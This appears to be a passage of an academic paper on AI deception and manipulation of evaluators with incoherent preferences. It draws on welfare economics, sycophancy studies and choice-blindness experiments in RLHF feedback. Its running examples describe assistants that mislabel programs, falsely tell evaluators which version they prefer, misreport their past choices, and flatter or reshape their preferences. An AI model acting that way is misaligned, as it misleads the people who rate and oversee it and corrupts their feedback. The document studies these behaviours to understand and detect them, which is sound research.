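The test could count only informed choices that stay the same under every wording. It would be inconclusive for the patch that passes 95 tests, but it could still detect many lies. If the assistant says that a patch passes 95 tests when it passes only 20, the evaluator would presumably reject it whether she heard "passes 20" or "fails 80".

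### Agreement among rankings

Another approach is to use several rankings and look for conclusions they share. An admissible ranking is a coherent ranking that keeps as many of an incoherent evaluator's preferences as possible. In the running example, a ranking can keep any two of the three preferences but not all three.

| Preference dropped | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| c over a | a, b, c |
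| a over b | b, c, a |
| b over c | c, a, b |

On this test, a false statement harms the evaluator if at least one admissible ranking puts what she got below what she would otherwise have had, and none puts it above. When the assistant passes off program c as program a, one ranking puts c below a, but the other two put it above. The rankings also split two to one on every other substitution among the three programs, so the test can't determine whether any of them harms her. But if she also compares them with a program that deletes her files, every admissible ranking puts that program last, so passing it off as program a harms her.

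These are also the rankings of the three raters in the earlier example of a majority cycle. For that group, agreement among the rankings means that no rater is better off and at least one is worse off. Why the rankings should matter for a single evaluator is less clear, since she doesn't hold any of them. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) mentions a proposal by Green and Hojman that might provide a reason. They treat apparently irrational choices as compromises among conflicting preferences that a person holds at the same time, and judge her welfare by what those preferences agree on.

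This test is very permissive. An assistant could mislabel a, b and c repeatedly and the test would never count this as harm, even if the evaluator would have swapped c for b if she had known which program she had. A test that considered the strength of her preferences would give more answers. In the uneven cycle from the discussion of fitted rewards, her weakest preference is for c over a. Dropping it leaves the ranking a, b, c, which makes c worse than a. But when her preferences are about equally strong, as in the original cycle, a small change in one of them could change which preference is dropped and reverse the answer.

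### Agreement among all possible preferences

Sobel goes further and considers every preference that a coherent person could have. He calls one belief more damaging than another, relative to a set of preferences, if acting on the first belief instead of the second, in the true state of the world, leaves nobody whose preferences are in the set better off and at least one such person worse off.

He also gives a definition that refers only to beliefs. A belief μ′ is more strongly deceptive than μ if the two differ and

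μ = pμ′ + (1 − p)δ,

where δ is certainty of the truth and p is at least 0 but less than 1. In other words, μ lies on the straight line between μ′ and the truth. Sobel proves that one belief is more damaging than another relative to all preferences exactly when it is more strongly deceptive.

Suppose a program might work (state 1), give wrong answers (state 2) or delete files (state 3), and in fact it works. The evaluator gives these states probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An assistant then changes her probabilities to 0.2, 0.48 and 0.32. Her new belief is strongly deceptive compared with the old one, because mixing it with the truth gives the old one back:

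0.625 × (0.2, 0.48, 0.32) + 0.375 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2).

Suppose the assistant changes her probabilities to 0.4, 0.6 and 0 instead. She is still less confident of the truth than she was, and less accurate as measured by belief misalignment. But the new belief is not strongly deceptive, because no mixture of it with the truth can give state 3 a probability of 0.2.

The new belief would help someone who is worried about losing her files. Suppose a backup takes an hour, and she would lose ten hours if she lost the files. At first, she expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 hours without a backup, so she makes one and wastes an hour. With the new belief, she skips the backup and loses nothing. But the same belief would harm someone who uses a program only if she thinks it is at least 45% likely to work. She would have used this one before, and now she turns it down.

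A short argument shows why a strongly deceptive belief never helps a coherent person. Let y be her best choice given μ and y′ her best choice given μ′, and let D be how much better y is for her than y′ in a given state. On average, D is at least zero by the probabilities in μ and at most zero by those in μ′. Because μ is a mixture of μ′ and the truth,

average of D under μ = p × (average of D under μ′) + (1 − p) × (D in the true state).

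The left side is at least zero, and the first term on the right is at most zero, so D must be at least zero in the true state. She therefore does at least as well there with μ as with μ′.

Sobel's theorem turns this preference-based test into a belief-based one. We can find out whether a belief is more damaging relative to all preferences by checking whether it is more strongly deceptive, without knowing what anyone wants.

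Sobel concludes that the proper definition of deception depends on what is known about the receiver's preferences. Suppose we know that she will accept or reject the program, gaining if she accepts one that works and losing if she accepts one that doesn't. Sobel shows that for such preferences, a belief is more damaging exactly when it moves the probability of a working program in the wrong direction. The belief (0.4, 0.6, 0) now counts as deceptive because it lowers that probability from 0.5 to 0.4.

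In the running example, whether a statement is strongly deceptive also depends on which belief we compare it with. If the assistant says "it is c" and the evaluator believes it, she becomes certain of the truth. Any other belief is strongly deceptive compared with that certainty, so both the false label and the vague statement that the program is "b or c" count. The false label is not strongly deceptive compared with her initial belief that all three versions are equally likely. It also makes her rule out b, which would help someone who had been wasting effort preparing for b.

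A more serious limitation is that Sobel's theorem covers only receivers who maximise expected utility, so "all preferences" means all coherent preferences. This evaluator doesn't maximise expected utility, and she may have no best choice among a, b and c.

The argument about D still works for a choice between two options, though, if her preferences take the cyclic form that Fishburn and LaValle described. D can then measure how strongly she prefers one result to the other in each state, and no step in the argument requires a ranking. If she is choosing between her program and b, a strongly deceptive belief cannot lead her to a result that she prefers in a direct comparison.

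### Choices she never contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel also look for agreement, but among a person's choices instead of among possible rankings. In their terms, she unambiguously chooses x over y if she would never choose y when x is available, whatever the other options are and whatever the "ancillary conditions", such as the wording or order of the options.

If we applied this literally, we would learn nothing about the evaluator in the running example, who chooses b over a 30% of the time. So we count only her majority choices, and suppose that she picks a when all three options are available. She then never picks b when a is available, so a beats b, and she never picks c when b is available, so b beats c. But neither a nor c beats the other, because she picks c when choosing between those two and a when choosing from all three. Bernheim and Rangel use the same pattern of choices as an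 example.

Swapping c for a is therefore neither better nor worse for her. But if the false label leads her to keep c when she could have had b, she ends up with a worse program.

These results depend heavily on what she picks from all three. If she picked b, then b would beat c, c would beat a, and neither a nor b would beat the other, so getting c instead of a would be an improvement. If we counted only her choices between pairs, the relation would form a cycle, and each program would lose to another. In RLHF, people typically compare two outputs at a time, so developers may not have the three-way choice they need.

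Bernheim and Rangel rank option a above option b if a person never chooses b when a is available. They prove that this ranking can't form a cycle if she chooses something from every finite set of options. If a ranked above b, b above c and c above a, she could choose nothing from the set of all three.

Their relation never implies that an option someone chose was worse for her than another one available. This is a problem if she chose it because of a lie. When the evaluator keeps c because she thinks it is a, she chooses c with b available. If this choice counts, b no longer beats c, so the lie has removed the evidence that it harmed her.

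Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding choices in which a person misperceives her options. For example, someone might choose x after hearing descriptions of x and y, but choose y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was too dark to read in, we have a reason to follow her choice of x. To identify such mistakes, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using evidence other than choices, such as a simple test of what the person knew. But we can exclude the evaluator's decision to keep c only after establishing that she had a false belief about her program. The method can therefore help us judge whether the deception harmed her, but we need evidence about her beliefs to detect the deception.

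The criterion is little help when the facts are clear but the framing changes her choice. If she accepts the patch under one wording and rejects it under another, the criterion ranks neither option above the other. We could ask which wording she would prefer to rely on, but Bernheim and Rangel treat her answer as one more choice, which could conflict with other such choices. They are willing to leave these cases undecided, which is why Infante and colleagues call the criterion "rather unhelpful".

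### Choices she would endorse

Reflection might settle some of the questions that her choices leave open. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a standard based on what a person would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. She is in these conditions with respect to a question or choice if:

1. She has seen all the available information relevant to it.
2. She has had enough time to think about it, given how difficult it is.

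A statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the evaluator's beliefs about that question further from those she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. It is manipulative with respect to a choice if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions. She endorses a belief or action if she regards it as rational or otherwise appropriate for her actual situation.

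Tarsney suggests measuring changes in belief by the distance between probability distributions. For choices, he calls a statement manipulative if it tends to make the evaluator choose something that she would regard, under semi-ideal conditions, as worse than what she would have chosen without it. This definition depends on the statement's effect on her choice, not on whether it used improper means.

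Tarsney chose this standard partly to avoid paternalism. If the aim were to give people the beliefs that the evidence supports, an AI might hide evidence of a vaccine's side effects from someone who would overreact to it. Under his standard, hiding it could be deceptive if that person would reach a different view after seeing it, even an irrational one.

In the running example, the false label is deceptive about which version the evaluator has, assuming that the available information would lead her to conclude that it is c. This assumption can fail because Tarsney counts only information available to humanity as a whole, such as material on the public internet. An error message that an AI has hidden without leaving a record might not count.

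The label can also be manipulative. Suppose that, without it, she would have recognised the program as c and swapped it for b. If she would consider c worse than b after reflection, the label has moved her away from a choice she would endorse. This is true even if she has no ranking of all three programs.

Reflection may not give a definite answer, though. Infante and colleagues criticise preference purification, a method economists use to try to recover the preferences a person would have if she made no mistakes. They argue that it assumes an "inner rational agent" with coherent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts the person's choices. Economists who use the method don't explain how this inner agent forms its preferences, or why they should be coherent.

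Infante and colleagues use an imagined example to show that removing mistakes from a person's choices might not make those choices consistent. Joe takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is just like Joe, except that he has the intelligence of Einstein, the self-control of Gandhi, a computer's memory and all published information. If none of this determines whether cake or fruit is better for him, he makes no mistake by following the same inclination as Joe, so his choices can also depend on the display.

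This objection applies only partly to Tarsney, who doesn't assume that people in semi-ideal conditions think rationally or have coherent preferences. But he needs them to endorse something definite. They are likely to do so for a belief about which program the evaluator has, but less likely to for a choice that depends on wording. People can also remain incoherent after someone explains the incoherence to them, as two of Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants did.

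Even if reflection removed the cycle in the evaluator's preferences, she might still lack a complete ranking. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose view Infante and colleagues discuss, argues that people who reason soundly will not have cyclic preferences but need not rank every pair of options. After reflection, the evaluator might conclude that none of a, b and c is better overall than the others, while still preferring all three to the program that deletes her files.

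*The econ within or the econ above* defends preference purification by appealing to structural rationality, roughly the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together. This defence doesn't need an inner rational agent. But the requirement doesn't determine which preference she should give up, since dropping any one of the three in the running example would satisfy it.

### The wish not to hold false beliefs

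An evaluator with cyclic preferences among programs may still have a consistent preference about her own beliefs. Fehige and Wessels (2019) argue in *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It* that most people, most of the time, want not to have false beliefs about most things. They want this for its own sake, and not only because false beliefs lead to bad decisions.

Fehige and Wessels hold that a person's welfare consists in the fulfilment of her desires. On this view, a false belief she wants not to have is itself part of the harm to her, whatever it causes her to do. She can be harmed this way without ever finding out, just as a dying author's wish to have her novel published is frustrated if it never appears.

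In the running example, the false label frustrates the evaluator's wish not to be wrong about which program she has, whether c is better or worse for her than a. The test also works for the three raters whose majority preferences form a cycle, because they can all want to know which program they are rating even though they rank the programs differently.

But it applies only to people who have this wish. Fehige and Wessels accept that the wish is probably not universal and that other desires can outweigh it. If the evaluator doesn't mind being wrong about when the assistant saved a file, a false belief about the time does not harm her in this way. If she does want the truth about her program, the false label harms her in one respect, but her cyclic preferences may not determine whether she is worse off overall.

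A harder test is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them even when criticism would be more useful. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that truthfulness is among the traits people most often say they want from AI, but notes that their preferences in practice may differ.

In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. They then chose the one they would most want to keep talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. The order of the conversations made no detectable difference.

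These participants may have been choosing a pleasant companion while still wanting accurate information, though. Those who picked the sycophantic AI were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging AI were more likely to say that its advice was the most objective.

Quality ratings are closer to the feedback that developers use in training. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than non-sycophantic ones, both in hypothetical scenarios and in live conversations. But someone may rate a flattering answer highly because she believes it. On Bernheim and Rangel's approach, this would be a reason to exclude the rating, not to treat it as evidence that she likes having false beliefs.

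Other results suggest the demand for flattery is limited. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants rated a chatbot without knowing which model or instructions it used, then said whether they wanted to use the same one for a future task. The researchers acted on this choice for some participants. If anything, participants liked a more sycophantic chatbot less than the baseline, although the differences were small and the baseline may already have been about as sycophantic as they wanted. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three sets of human preference data and found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

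None of these results shows the same person asking for the truth and then knowingly choosing a falsehood. People may consistently want to avoid false beliefs but sometimes fail because they can't tell that an answer is false. Or that wish may be weaker and vary by subject. For example, an evaluator might want the truth about which program she has but be happy to get undeserved praise for her instructions.

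The table applies the five tests to three kinds of incoherence. In the cyclic case, the assistant passes off c as a, and the evaluator picks a when offered all three options. In the frame-dependent case, the assistant describes a patch truthfully but mentions only the tests that the patch passes. In the last case, the assistant gives false praise to an evaluator who says she wants accuracy but rewards flattery.

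| Test | Cyclic preferences | Frame-dependent preferences | Conflict between stated wishes and choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed comparison | Worse if she could have had b, but not if she could have had a | No single answer, because her informed choice depends on the wording | Worse if she would choose an accurate answer over praise she knew was false |
| Agreement among admissible rankings | No answer within the cycle, but worse if she gets the program that deletes files | No answer if one ranking favours accepting the patch and another favours rejecting it | No answer if one ranking favours accuracy and another favours flattery |
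| Unambiguous choice | Worse if she could have had b, undecided if she could have had a | Undecided | Favours flattery if she always chooses it, unless we exclude choices based on false beliefs |
| Semi-ideal conditions | Deceptive about the version, and manipulative if it stops her making a swap she would endorse | Not deceptive about the test results, and manipulative only if she would endorse a different decision | Deceptive if she would reject the praise after seeing the evidence |
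| Wish not to hold false beliefs | Harmed by the false belief, whichever program is better | Not harmed in this way, because she has no false belief | Harmed if she wants the truth about the subject of the praise |

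## False claims about what the evaluator wants

In the running example, the assistant gives the evaluator a false belief about a program, but it could also mislead her about her own preferences. Suppose it delivers version c, labels it correctly, and tells her, "This is the version you want most," and she believes it. Her preferences form a cycle, so for every version there is another she prefers, and the assistant's claim is false.

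Here, "the version you want most" means the one she prefers to each of the others in a direct comparison. If it meant the version she would pick when offered all three, there could be an answer. For instance, if she reliably picked a, the claim about c would be false.

### Three readings of the claim

In 1905, when France had no king, Bertrand Russell discussed the sentence "The present King of France is bald". On his analysis, the sentence asserts that France has exactly one king and that he is bald. The first part is false, so the whole statement is false. Similarly, the assistant asserts that the evaluator prefers one version to all the others, and that this version is c. No such version exists, so the claim is false. If the assistant knows this and intends her to believe the claim, it has deceived her under the traditional definition, which requires intentionally causing a false belief.

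P. F. Strawson objected in 1950 that someone who calls the king of France wise presupposes that there is a king rather than asserting it. If there is no king, the question of whether the statement is true or false doesn't arise. On this view, the claim about c is neither true nor false, so the evaluator's belief that c is her favourite isn't false either.

The evaluator may still come to believe the assistant's false presupposition that she has a favourite. But she may have believed it already. Tversky's participants were almost certain that their preferences were transitive, and someone like them would assume she had a favourite. In that case, the assistant would have relied on her mistake without causing it.

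The third reading uses supervaluation, a method that Bas van Fraassen introduced in the 1960s for sentences with names that refer to nothing. Philosophers later applied it to vague words. Under this method, a statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Here, the obvious ways to make the evaluator's preferences precise are the three rankings that each keep two of her three preferences. Version c comes first in only one of them, so the claim that she wants it most is neither true nor false.

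Under supervaluation, it is true that there is a version she wants most, because every ranking puts some version first. But it isn't true of a, b or c in particular that she wants it most. The presupposition that was false on Strawson's view is therefore true on this one.

| Claim | Russell | Strawson | Supervaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "c is the version you want most" | False | Neither | Neither |
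| "There is a version you want most" | False | False | True |
| "The program that deletes your files is the one you want most" | False | Neither | False |
| "You prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a" | True | True | False |

Strawson's answer about the destructive program seems wrong, because the evaluator would choose any of the other three over it. He later allowed for cases like this. For example, if someone says the king of France visited an exhibition, and the exhibition is the topic, we can call the statement false.

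A more awkward problem is that, under supervaluation, an assistant that accurately described the evaluator's cycle would be saying something false, because no ranking contains all three of her preferences. The rankings are therefore a poor test of whether statements about her actual preferences are true. They might work for claims about what is best for her overall, if there were a reason to use them that way.

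### Beliefs that are neither true nor false

If the claim about c is neither true nor false, we could extend the definition of deception to cover any belief that isn't true. The evaluator relies on her belief about c just as she would rely on a false one, and the assistant knows that it isn't true. It would be odd for deception to depend on whether sentences like "The present king of France is bald" are false or neither true nor false.

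But this extension would cover too much. Suppose a program is borderline short, so that on a supervaluation account "this program is short" is neither true nor false. An assistant that knew this and called the program short would count as deceiving anyone it convinced, and many ordinary descriptions would count as deception too.

Measures of belief would also need to change. Belief misalignment, for example, counts every fact as either 1 or 0. Researchers could give "c is your favourite" a value of 1/2, but then an evaluator who was 50% confident in it would count as perfectly accurate, even if she wrongly thought there was a definite answer she hadn't worked out yet.

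We can avoid extending the definition by looking at what else the listener comes to believe. Someone who hears that a program is short doesn't usually conclude that it falls clearly on one side of a sharp line, but someone who hears that c is the version she wants most will usually conclude that she prefers it to the other two.

### Whether her preferences settle the question

That conclusion is false because the evaluator doesn't prefer c to b. Russell and Strawson can agree on this, since it doesn't presuppose that she has a favourite. A supporter of supervaluation can instead say that the rankings differ on which version comes first, so her preferences don't settle the question in favour of c, although she now believes they do.

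On all three views, there is a fact about whether her preferences single out c, and she is wrong about it. Developers could check this by repeating the comparisons, without first deciding which version she really wants. Even if she already thought she had a favourite, she didn't think it was c until the assistant told her.

If an evaluator's incoherent preferences leave her with no favourite, that is a fact about her, and she can be wrong about it. This partly answers the argument that she cannot be deceived because there is no fact about what she wants.

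One objection is that the evaluator may form no belief about her preferences. She might treat "the version you want most" as a pleasantry, like a waiter's praise for her order. We can test this by asking whether she would be surprised to learn that she usually chooses b over c, or would turn down a chance to compare them because she thought she knew the answer. If neither is true, the assistant probably hasn't given her the false belief.

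The assistant might also have made an honest mistake. A reward model fitted only to comparisons of a with b and b with c gives the highest score to a. If the assistant relied on that model and told the evaluator that her favourite was a, it would misinform her without deceiving her.

Even when the assistant deceives the evaluator, the program she receives isn't necessarily worse. But the false belief can still affect what she does, since she may keep c without looking at b, which she would usually have chosen over c. The assistant could instead have told her that she usually chooses c over a but b over c.

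### Claims to be pursuing "your goals"

An AI might say that it is pursuing "your goals" when it is pursuing something else, such as a high score from its reward model at the user's expense. The claim would then be false and misleading even if the user's goals were coherent.

If an evaluator's goals are incoherent, an AI that claims to be pursuing them can also mislead her about how far they determine what it does. In the uneven cycle discussed earlier, two assistants trained on the same preferences by different methods could deliver different versions of the program, and both could claim to be pursuing her goals. She would be wrong to conclude that her goals alone determined which version she got, because the developers' choice of training method also mattered.

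A claim about a group can mislead in the same way. For every version in the earlier majority cycle, two of the three raters prefer some other version. An assistant that called c "the version our users want most" would imply a kind of majority support that no version has.

Claims about particular goals are safer. An assistant that protects the evaluator's files can truthfully say that it is doing something she wants.

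### Being misled about a past choice

Even if an evaluator has no settled preference between two outputs, there is a fact about which one she picked yesterday. An AI that tells her she picked the other one is making an ordinary false claim. Experiments on "choice blindness", the apparent failure to notice that someone has switched the outcome of one's choice, suggest that people often don't challenge such claims.

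Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials (13%). They noticed at most 26% of the swaps when every sign of detection was counted, including what they said in interviews afterwards.

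Some participants who were handed the face they had rejected justified their choice with features that only that face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were holding. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of choices the experimenter hadn't switched.

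The effect also occurs with food and drink. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010), supermarket shoppers chose between two jams or two teas, then sampled their choice again after the experimenters had secretly switched the contents. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

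Detection rates vary and depend on when researchers ask. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of 264 changes to ratings they had given. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that adolescents detected about 10% of changes at the time, but more than half in retrospect. For choices in an identification task, *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports detection rates of 18.9% at the time and 60.9% at some point.

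These gaps could mean that many people notice a swap but don't mention it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe et al., 2025) tested this with 64 people in two computer-based experiments, each with eight swaps per person. After explaining the trick, the researchers asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. They also measured pupil size, which increases with surprise.

| Images | Swaps reported at the time | Swaps reported at the time or afterwards |
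|---|---|---|
| Colour photographs | 56.4% | 92.1% |
| Black-and-white faces | 59.8% | 71.7% |

On average, participants' pupils widened after swaps, including those they didn't report at the time. Ten people in the first experiment never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the swaps were part of it. Others assumed they had pressed the wrong key.

Grassi and colleagues estimate that participants had noticed 65.5% of the swaps they didn't report. Participants later identified 83% of the unreported swaps for colour photographs, but only 29% for faces. They might have worked out some of these only after learning about the trick. Even so, the results make it unsafe to treat silence as a sign of a false belief. A participant who notices the swap and plays along hasn't been deceived about her choice, but one who decides that she must have pressed the wrong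 key has been deceived into a false belief about what she did.

### Choice blindness in feedback on language models

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to the kind of feedback used in RLHF. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. In four of each person's trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked them to justify the choice. They objected in 18 of these 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

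In one trial, a participant chose a response that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant defended it as "specific and accurate".

Such clear cases were a minority, however. Wu used language models to classify the justifications and checked the results by hand.

| What the participant wrote | Trials |
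|---|---|
| Said that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had actually chosen | 69 |
| Gave reasons that fitted the substituted response | 42 |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either one | 71 |

The 42 trials in the third row, or 21%, are the best evidence that people were misled about their choice. But some participants in these trials may have known about the swap and gone along with it, as some did in Grassi and colleagues' experiments. Those who gave reasons for their original choice may have remembered it without realising that the page showed something else.

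Wu argues that unspoken detection makes no difference to training, because rating platforms record what people choose, not what they notice. But whether people noticed the swaps does affect whether they were deceived. The swaps came after participants had chosen, so a platform would already have recorded their original answers. The experiment therefore shows that people accept a false account of their feedback, not that the feedback itself was wrong. A false account could still affect training if an AI showed evaluators a false record of their earlier choices and asked them to confirm it.

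Using language models as judges doesn't remove the problem. Wu tested 15 models, none of them recent, by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. When Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, four accepted the claim significantly more often, and one of them went from 1.5% to 51.7%. The models that had corrected a calm misstatement mostly gave way when the experimenter described their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider. The median rate of giving way was 91.4% among the 13 models with valid results in this condition.

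### Claims that make themselves true

A false claim about what someone prefers might change her preference so that the claim becomes true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, found evidence of something similar. They repeated the card trick with 40 people and then asked them to choose from the same pairs again. Participants repeated their original choice 93.3% of the time when there had been no swap, but 56.6% when there had been one. At the end, they also rated rejected faces higher if the experimenter had presented them as chosen (5.2 out of 10, versus 4.6).

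When participants hadn't detected the swap, they repeated their original choice only 43.8% of the time. That figure may exaggerate the effect, since people with weak preferences are probably less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway. Grassi and colleagues suggest that such results reflect changes of mind combined with fading memories.

People can also turn against something they wanted because of what they believe about their actions. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people confidently rejected outcomes they had wanted when an incorrect action had led to them, and that this changed their later preferences.

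In these experiments, people's preferences changed after they were misled about something they had done, not after they were simply told what they preferred. Suppose the assistant tells the evaluator "You prefer a to c" when she usually chooses c, and she accepts this and usually chooses a from then on. If her preference changes as soon as she accepts the claim, she never has a false belief about what she now prefers. The prisoner in Sartre's story also tells a lie that turns out to be true, about his comrade's hiding place, but the assistant's lie becomes true because the evaluator accepts it.

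The evaluator is still deceived if she concludes that she preferred *a* all along. She is also deceived for a time if she believes the claim today but her preference doesn't change until tomorrow. The prediction "You will prefer *a* once you have used it" would avoid both problems if it came true.

Reversing any one of her three preferences would also remove the cycle and leave her with one of the three admissible rankings. Telling her "You prefer b to a", for example, would put b first. An assistant with this much influence could make any of the versions her favourite with one sentence, and could choose whichever was easiest for it to produce. It could then truthfully tell her that this was the version she wanted most. The result would be the best available according to her new preferences, but it would be unclear whether it was the best according to her old ones. She might have a false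 belief about what she used to prefer, but that hardly seems to be the main thing wrong with what the assistant did.

### Changing a preference without a false belief

*Manipulation and Deception* (Cohen, 2017) describes deception as intentionally convincing someone of a falsehood, and manipulation as intentionally influencing someone by means that compromise good judgment. A deceiver gives someone false information but leaves their judgment working normally, whereas a manipulator interferes with how it works.

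Cohen uses this distinction to argue that causing a false belief, even intentionally, isn't enough for deception. In one of his examples, a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to believe the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. In another, a shop advertises a discount for cash instead of a surcharge for credit cards, and customers wrongly conclude it is cheaper than the shop next door. Neither business has communicated anything false, so Cohen counts both cases as manipulation.

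He is mainly interested in manipulation that causes false beliefs, but his account also covers manipulation that causes none. He imagines Paul manipulating Mary's emotions to make her like him. Mary forms some false beliefs in the process, but Paul didn't intend them, so he hasn't deceived her. If she had formed no false beliefs, he would still have manipulated her, and there would be even less reason to call it deception.

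An assistant can change an evaluator's preferences without deceiving her. Suppose it plays cheerful music whenever version a is on the screen, until she likes a more than c. If she has not come to believe anything false, the assistant has at most manipulated her. If it gives her good reasons to care more about clarity than speed and she comes to prefer a, it has neither deceived nor manipulated her. If it convinces her that she has always preferred a when she hasn't, it has deceived her about the past, and any change in her preference is a further effect.

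Cohen's account of deception is narrower than the traditional definition when accurate wording causes a false belief. Suppose the assistant says that one patch "passes 95 of 100 tests" and that another "fails 5 of 100 tests", intending the evaluator to think that the first did better. If she does, the assistant has deceived her under the traditional definition, but Cohen would call this manipulation because both descriptions are accurate. He could, however, treat "This is the version you want most" as deception if it convinced her that she preferred c to both of the others, because he counts what a speaker falsely implies as well as what the speaker states.

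Cohen holds that deception is always wrong unless something outweighs it, while manipulation often needs no excuse. His examples of innocent manipulation are mostly everyday ones, such as smiling to ease a conversation. Manipulating an evaluator's preferences is harder to excuse, even if she never believes anything false, because it also changes the standard by which she will judge the assistant's later work.

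## Telling a deceived evaluator from an inconsistent one

Developers often have only a record of what an evaluator chose. Suppose she usually picks program a over program b on Monday and b over a on Tuesday. The assistant may have misled her on one of those days, or she may have known the facts both times and have preferences that depend on how the programs are shown.

A single reversal would be weak evidence of either deception or inconsistency. An evaluator who picks option *a* 70% of the time would pick *a* on Monday and *b* on Tuesday 21% of the time by chance (0.7 × 0.3). So suppose she makes many comparisons, and picks *a* 70% of the time on Monday and 30% on Tuesday.

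### One record, two explanations

Suppose program a is clearer than program b, and the screen shows a first on Monday and b first on Tuesday. The table gives two explanations of her choices. Both use the logistic formula with β = 1, so she chooses a program with an advantage of 0.85 70% of the time.

| | If she was deceived | If she is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| What she favours | The clearer program, by 0.85 | The program shown first, by 0.85 |
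| Which program she thinks is clearer on Monday | a | a |
| Which program she thinks is clearer on Tuesday | b, because the assistant swapped the descriptions | a |
| How often she picks a on Monday | 70% | 70% |
| How often she picks a on Tuesday | 30% | 30% |

The explanations predict exactly the same choices, so collecting more comparisons under the same conditions would not help.

Deception can also make coherent preferences look cyclic. Suppose the evaluator values a at 1.69, b at 0.85 and c at 0. She picks a over b 70% of the time, and b over c equally often. When she compares c with a, the assistant labels c as a, and a as b. She thinks she is comparing a with b, so she picks c 70% of the time. Her choices match those in the running example, although a single ranking produced them. They also fail the triangle inequality, but that rules out a mixture of rankings only if she knew which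 programs she was comparing.

### Why behaviour does not determine preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which includes all her biases and mistakes. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, which is a rule for acting in each situation. They assume that an observer knows her policy π perfectly and knows how her environment works.

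Their Theorem 1 shows that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. So without some assumption about how rational the evaluator is, her behaviour is compatible with her wanting anything.

One might hope to rule out such planners by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function. They identify three odd explanations that fit any policy:

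1. She wants nothing, and her planner always outputs the policy she follows.
2. She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she maximises her immediate reward.
3. She gets a reward of −1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and she minimises her immediate reward.

They prove that each of these is at most slightly more complex than the simplest explanation, as long as the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They also prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation of about the same complexity, so simplicity cannot be used to tell what someone wants from its exact opposite. They argue, but do not prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the three odd ones.

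Under the second odd explanation, the evaluator wanted a on Monday and b on Tuesday, and she got what she wanted both times. If that were true, a lie could never lead her to a worse choice, because whatever she chose would be best for her.

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open that we can know what people want, but they think this requires "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply them. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

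### What remains unknown when beliefs are known

Lang and colleagues make much stronger assumptions. They keep their earlier assumptions of a fixed return function G, logistic choices and unlimited comparisons, and also assume that developers know the evaluator's beliefs. A matrix B represents these beliefs by giving the probability she assigns to each course of events after seeing each possible log. The product BG lists the return she expects after each log.

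Their Theorem 5.2 shows that another return function G̃ fits the same feedback if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ satisfies two conditions. Its expected value must be zero after every log she might see (BG′ = 0), and it must be possible to produce it by adding up rewards for individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. Feedback determines G up to a constant only if this set contains nothing but zero.

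This follows from how she chooses. The log-odds of her choices reveal the differences between the returns she expects after different logs. Adding G′ leaves those expected returns unchanged, and adding c raises them all equally, so neither affects her choices.

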